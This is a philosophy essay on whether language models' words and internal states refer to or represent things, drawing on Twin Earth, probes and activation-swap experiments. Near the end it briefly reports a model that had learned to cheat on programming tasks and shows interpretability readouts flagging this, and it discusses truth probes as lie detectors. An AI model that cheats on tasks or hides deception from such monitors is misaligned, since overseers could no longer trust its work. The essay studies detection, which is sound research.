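Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant tracks that accidentally spelled English sentences. They think it obviously would have no philosophical importance, however fluent it became. But an externalist would also deny that this model's words refer, since ant tracks have no history of reference, and could still say that a model trained on Wikipedia is different. The example therefore doesn't support Baggio and Murphy's view over the externalist's.

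*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a milder worry, that an appeal to natural history can make reference look too thin, as if it were only a connection from a model's output through the training data to an object. Luke's case suggests that reference is sometimes nearly that thin, but most people's use of most words involves much more, including what they can recognise and do.

### Systems that take in images and act

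Putnam's machine and the octopus had only text. Many current systems also take in photographs, search the web, run programs and fill in forms on real websites. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover such systems. One of their examples was a model given plenty of text and photographs but no information about which words went with which pictures. They accepted that a system could learn some meaning if its training data connected words with pictures, and developers now commonly train models on captioned pictures.

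*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) correctly cautions that even a model that takes in images has only mediated access to the world. But Ruth's access to Daniel was also mediated, by light and by the images on her retinas.

Access to tools weakens Putnam's reason for denying that a machine's words refer to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine someone asking Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, in New York, to the university. She remembers which subway line to take, whereas a language model, they say, has no memories of the place. But a system that checks the transport company's website can give a different answer when the line is closed, so it responds to how things are now, unlike Putnam's machine.

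A system's actions can also connect it with one particular person. If Ruth learns which surgery Daniel uses and asks a system to book him an appointment there, the system may book one for another patient called Daniel. It will then have got the wrong man, even if the confirmation on her screen looks correct.

This doesn't prove that the system refers to anyone. A vending machine delivers cola when someone presses the button marked "cola", and nobody thinks the machine is talking about cola. But a booking system can do much more with a name. It may find two patients called Daniel, ask Ruth for his date of birth, and cancel the appointment if she says it chose the wrong Daniel. The more a system does of this kind, the less it resembles the ants. Being unable to act doesn't rule out reference, though, since Luke can refer to Peano without being able to do anything to him.

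### Meaning for readers, reference and understanding

Nobody in this debate denies that readers can find meaning in a model's text and learn from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this *ersatz* meaning. On their view, readers in effect pretend that a competent speaker produced the text, and should choose the interpretation they can expect to benefit them most. Baggio and Murphy worry that if a model's words were meaningless in themselves, only competing interpretations would make its statements false. They give the example "Peano taught in Bologna". Peano taught in Turin, so a reader who took "Bologna" to mean Turin would end up with a true belief, but no sensible reader would do so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that readers do better in the long run by sticking to ordinary English. That seems right, but then it is natural to say that the sentence is false in English, whoever reads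 it.

A model may not refer to anyone even if its words do. A photocopy of Ruth's letter about Daniel contains a name that refers to Daniel, but the photocopier isn't referring to him. Mandelkern and Linzen defend only the claim that a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model refers as a speaker does. Baggio and Murphy similarly propose, in different terms, that a model's summary of physics papers can be *about* electrons although the model can't refer to them. A speaker plausibly needs something like an intention in order to refer, so the argument from missing intentions is more persuasive when applied to the model than to its words.

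Understanding is different from reference, since Luke can refer to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him or his work. In a section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues distinguish what understanding is from how we could tell whether a model has it. They found no definitive reason to think that models trained in this way could never understand language, or to be sure that they could. Models have since become far more capable, which matters mainly for how we could tell whether they understand.

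Bender and Koller define understanding as working out someone's communicative intent from her words. Suppose Ruth types, "He coughed all the way and wouldn't take my water," and a chatbot replies that she seems worried about him and lists the signs that a cough needs a doctor. By that definition, the chatbot has done at least part of what understanding her requires. It couldn't tell which twin she was worried about, but Ruth's sister couldn't have either if she had heard the same words.

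## Whether the internal states of an AI system have determinate content

Even if the name "Daniel" in a chatbot's reply refers to the man Ruth met, nothing inside the model has to represent him. The name might refer to him only because people use it that way. The natural way to find out what the model itself represents is to look inside it, and researchers can do this far more thoroughly with a network than with a brain. This puts them closer than anyone else to the position of the observer in Wittgenstein's remark. They can copy all the network's weights, record its *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing an input), and run the same input again with a few of those numbers changed.

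David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets researchers a similar task for AI systems. They would work out a system's beliefs and goals, or whatever it has that resembles them, from computational facts, such as a network's weights, activations and history. They would also use relevant facts about the environment, so they wouldn't look only inside the system.

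### The Othello board

A *probe* is a small classifier that identifies a property of an input from a network's activations. Researchers build probes much as they build brain decoders. They record activations for inputs whose properties they already know, then fit a model to them. In a well-known early case from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board. The network was trained only to predict legal moves and never received a picture of a board. As Chalmers explains, probes could nevertheless identify from its activations which discs were on which squares.

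This shows that the activations carry information about the board, but not that the network uses it. The dust on a library shelf carries information about which books people borrow, even if no librarian consults it. To test whether the network uses the information, the researchers also altered the activations. When they changed a state that the probe decoded as a black disc on square e4 to one it decoded as a white disc, the network's next moves suited the altered board. Chalmers thinks this makes a stronger case that the network represents the board. He is right, because altering information that the network did not use would not have changed its moves.

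It was still unclear how the network represented the discs. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that simple probes worked better if they sorted the discs into those of the player about to move and those of the opponent, instead of into black and white. The two descriptions group the discs the same way on any single turn, but experiments can distinguish them over several turns, because a disc that belongs to the player about to move belongs to the opponent one turn later.

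Other rival descriptions fit a network's activations equally well in every case. Suppose players in another country use letters for rows and numbers for columns, the reverse of Li's lists. Swapping rows and columns leaves Othello's rules and opening position unchanged, so these players could produce the same lists of moves. A network that learned from their lists could have the same activations as Li's, but its state for "e4" would correspond to a different square.

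### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read and altered the states of much larger networks, the Claude models made by the company Anthropic. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, describes a state in words. It works roughly like this:

1. The researchers take the activations at one layer, or stage of processing, and calculate how a small change in them would affect the tokens the model produces then or later.
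2. They average these effects over a thousand prompts, to find what such a change typically does.
3. For any new state, they can then list the tokens that it would typically make the model more likely to produce.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the middle layers, the list included "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that corresponded to "spider" with the part that corresponded to "ant", and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54 per cent of trials on the smallest of three models and 70 per cent on each of the other two.

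Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs, and that the "spider" state does not simply contain some of the answer "8".

The researchers also tested whether one state could serve many purposes. When they swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in reply to three prompts about France. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept had shown up only weakly.

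These experiments narrow down what a state represents much better than a probe alone. If a state occurs when the prompt is about France, and replacing it changes what the model produces about France's capital, language and continent, it would be unreasonable to say that the state represents only the letters in "France". But the same network can hold the same information in more than one place. In another experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So there is no single answer to which language the model represents the passage as being in during the swap.

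The lens also gives only a list of words, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that listing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete sentence would leave open whether the system had it as a goal or as a belief about what somebody else wanted.

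### One text, two planets

Suppose engineers on Earth train a network on everything people wrote before 1750, and engineers on Putnam's Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers is XYZ, do the same. The two collections are identical letter for letter. The engineers also use the same program, start from the same random weights and present the texts in the same order. The networks will then end up with exactly the same weights, and any prompt will produce exactly the same activations in both. (Computer chips, unlike Oscar and his double, aren't mostly water, so the comparison avoids the flaw in Putnam's original story.)

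Both networks have a state that the Jacobian lens would label "water". The main theories of content disagree about whether it represents the same thing on each planet:

| Where content comes from | What follows for the two "water" states |
|---|---|
| The history of the words | They represent different liquids, if a network's states can inherit reference from its training text |
| The function that training gives a state | They represent the same facts about text if training selects only for predicting text, but different liquids if it selects for being right about the liquid |
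| Shared structure alone | Each state fits both liquids equally well |
| The state's role inside the system, as with narrow content | They have the same content |
| Conscious experience | They have the same content if the networks have the same experiences, and none of their own if they have no experience |
| Nothing, as Kripke's sceptic holds | There is no fact about what either state represents |

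Even if the states do represent different liquids, every probe and every swap would give the same result on both networks. A researcher who had only one of the networks, and no record of its origin, would have to find out where the text was written to tell which liquid its state represented.

The case also counts against an inference some researchers have drawn from comparing models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as models become larger and more capable, they increasingly agree about which inputs are similar to which. They suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that such agreement doesn't show what the models' states represent. The networks on Earth and Twin Earth agree perfectly, although they learned from people living beside different liquids.

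There is also a statistical reason for caution. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

### True, or just commonly said

A probe that could detect whether a model represents a statement as true would let us check whether the model was producing statements it represented as false. Building one seems easy. Researchers collect true and false statements, record the model's activations for each, and train a probe to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. If the probe also does well on new statements, they may conclude that they have found how the model represents truth.

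But most true statements in such a collection are also things people commonly say, and most of the false ones are not, so a probe that detects what people commonly say could do just as well. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two methods of finding truth in a model's activations. The probes failed to generalise in very basic ways, for example when a statement contained a "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that better results wouldn't be enough to show that a probe detects truth, because many other properties can go along with truth in the examples researchers use.

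Researchers can separate some of these properties by choosing statements that have one and not the other. "Australia" and "Sydney" probably occur together more often than "Australia" and "Canberra". So a probe that classifies "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false isn't just responding to how often the words occur together. It might still be responding to what encyclopedias say, which is much harder to separate from truth because researchers usually consult encyclopedias to find out which statements are true.

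Some failures are also ambiguous. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw". Suppose a probe also classifies "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" as true. The state it reads may represent truth and now be mistaken, or it may represent what people commonly say and still be correct. The activations are the same in either case. This is the disjunction problem again, and it matters in practice because a state that represents only what people say would be a poor guide to whether a model was lying.

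### What training rewards

Williams proposes looking at how the model came to behave as it does. He follows Shea in holding that a system's tasks depend on which outcomes led it to keep behaving that way. While a model is learning to predict text, its success depends only on which token actually came next, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. By that standard, the answer "Warsaw" is still a success after the capital has moved, as long as people keep writing it.

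Later training on people's ratings is different. If the raters mark down false answers because they are false, truth helps explain why the model now answers as it does. By this standard, "Warsaw" is a mistake. Williams notes that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reached a similar conclusion in "The Vector Grounding Problem" (2023). They argue that a history of selection can help connect the numbers inside a language model to the things in the world they are about, even if the model has never had a camera or a body.

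Appealing to training is a promising way to explain how a state could be wrong, but it doesn't fully distinguish truth from other things training might select for. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so if they all share a misconception, training will reward the model for repeating it. We could say that training selects for truth and raters sometimes misjudge it, or that training selects for whatever raters accept. The first description is more natural, since raters are trying to reward true answers. But it relies on the raters' intentions, which is acceptable only if we are explaining a model's content and not content in general.

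Knowing the whole system's task also doesn't settle what each state inside it represents. Williams points out that a model trained only to predict text might work out a country's real capital as an intermediate step. If the text so far seemed to come from someone bad at geography, the model could then adjust its answer to imitate that person.

### Maps inside the model

Some of an AI system's inner states seem to form something like a map. According to Williams, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's activations. The states for events were arranged in the order the events happened. But such a match is easy to find, since five spoons in a drawer can be matched just as well to five stations on a line.

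Like Shea, Williams therefore requires that the system use the match. Its processing must respond to the relations between its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations fit the relations between the things outside it.

For the first requirement, he cites a study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick of how models name capitals. At certain layers, the models turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a list of numbers to the activations. When the researchers added the same list to the state for China, the model tended towards "Beijing". The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but the result suggests that the distance and direction between two states can affect what the model does next, whereas the order of the spoons doesn't affect what anyone cooks.

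For the second, Williams considers an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), who used probes to find activations that seemed to encode latitude and longitude. When they moved the model's internal state for a city away from the city's real coordinates, the model became much worse at naming the country the city was in. Moving the state closer helped only slightly. This is better evidence than the probes alone, but places that are close together also tend to appear together in text. The model might depend on a map of how people write about cities, which resembles a map of where the cities are.

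Williams proposes an experiment that could separate these possibilities. Researchers would adjust a model's states to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely and, separately, to match common pairs of words such as "Nigeria" and "Lagos". If the model depends on a map of the world, the first adjustment should improve its performance more. For a model that had only learned to predict text, "performance" would mean how well it predicted tokens, even where the most likely token made the sentence false.

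This is a good test because it compares two definite proposals about what a state represents, and it is clear what would count in favour of each. But it couldn't distinguish Earth's rivers from Twin Earth's, since a map that fits one planet fits the other just as well.

### When any algorithm fits

Researchers who try to explain a network's behaviour often propose an algorithm and then look for its steps in the activations. For example, given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a good model will continue with "Juana". Perhaps it first identifies the giver and then outputs the other person's name.

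To test this, researchers need a map from activations to the steps of the algorithm. They use it to find the part of the activations that is supposed to show who is giving, replace that part with the corresponding part from another sentence, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it nearly always does, they may conclude that the network carries out the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, this test is far too easy to pass. Any algorithm for a task can fit any network perfectly, provided that:

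- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- every layer of the network keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
- at every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network gets the task right.

The theorem covers replacements that other inputs could have produced, which are the kind researchers normally make. Roughly, it holds because a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and then select activations that lead to the required output. Similarly, we could "find" any message in any page of random letters if we were free to write the message into the codebook.

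Their experiments show that this can actually happen. With a flexible map, the algorithm for the mango sentence fitted language models perfectly while their weights were still random and they couldn't do the task. So in practice, a perfect score doesn't require the last assumption. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn a suitable map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs, but the maps in these experiments did work on test sentences that the researchers had left out of training.

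The obvious response is to allow only simple maps. A *linear* map, which in these experiments could do little more than rotate the activations, came close to a perfect fit only on a fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues reply that some information in networks seems to be nonlinear, so this restriction may hide real structure, and they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. This problem is serious but not hopeless, because simpler and simpler maps became sufficient as their largest model learned the task. We would expect this if training had put something like the algorithm into the network, and it would be a strange coincidence otherwise.

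Lewis's view that some interpretations are more eligible than others could support a preference for simple maps, although he was concerned with natural properties in the world, not rotations of activations. The theorem is also a weaker objection to the spider experiment than it may seem, because Gurnee and colleagues calculated their word labels in advance from average effects rather than adjusting them until the swaps succeeded.

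### Keeping a log of thoughts

Chalmers proposes that researchers eventually build a *thought log*, a continuous record of what a system believes and wants. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain move has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a win, and the goal of making that move. To avoid arguing about whether such systems have minds, he counts anything that plays a similar role to a belief or a goal as one. By this standard, even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

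Researchers are a long way from being able to do this. Most probes can find only what they were trained to detect, so they would miss any thought nobody had anticipated. Chalmers describes a partial improvement by Feng and colleagues (2024), who used separate probes for names and countries and another to find which were linked. They could then recover a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy" without training a new probe for every combination of person and country.

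A log would also require a theory of which facts give a state its content. Chalmers thinks most theories rely on what causes a state, how the system uses it, or both. He concedes that use often leaves content indeterminate and that nobody has a complete theory.

How much this matters depends on what the rival descriptions predict. In one study that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a model so that it produced "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if it had acquired a new belief. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". If a log recorded a belief about where the tower was, we would expect the wrong output. The state's content may be indeterminate, or it may be something narrower that the word "belief" describes badly. Either way, further experiments can tell us more.

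By contrast, whether a calculator program represents addition or a function that differs only for numbers too long for any computer to store will never affect anything it displays. Nobody responsible for the program needs to settle that question before relying on it. Much the same is true of a warning sign. When Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the readout as it began to answer an ordinary request for a program to check credit card numbers. They didn't appear in a comparable model that hadn't learned to cheat. This is useful to know even if philosophers never agree on what those states represent. (The researchers don't claim that every harmful plan would show up in this way, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass the states that the lens can read.)

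However, predicting a system's output isn't always enough to tell whom its thoughts are about. If Ruth and her double each asked one of two identical systems to book her brother "Daniel" a doctor's appointment, the systems' thought logs would contain the same goal, and nobody could tell from either log which brother was going to see the doctor.
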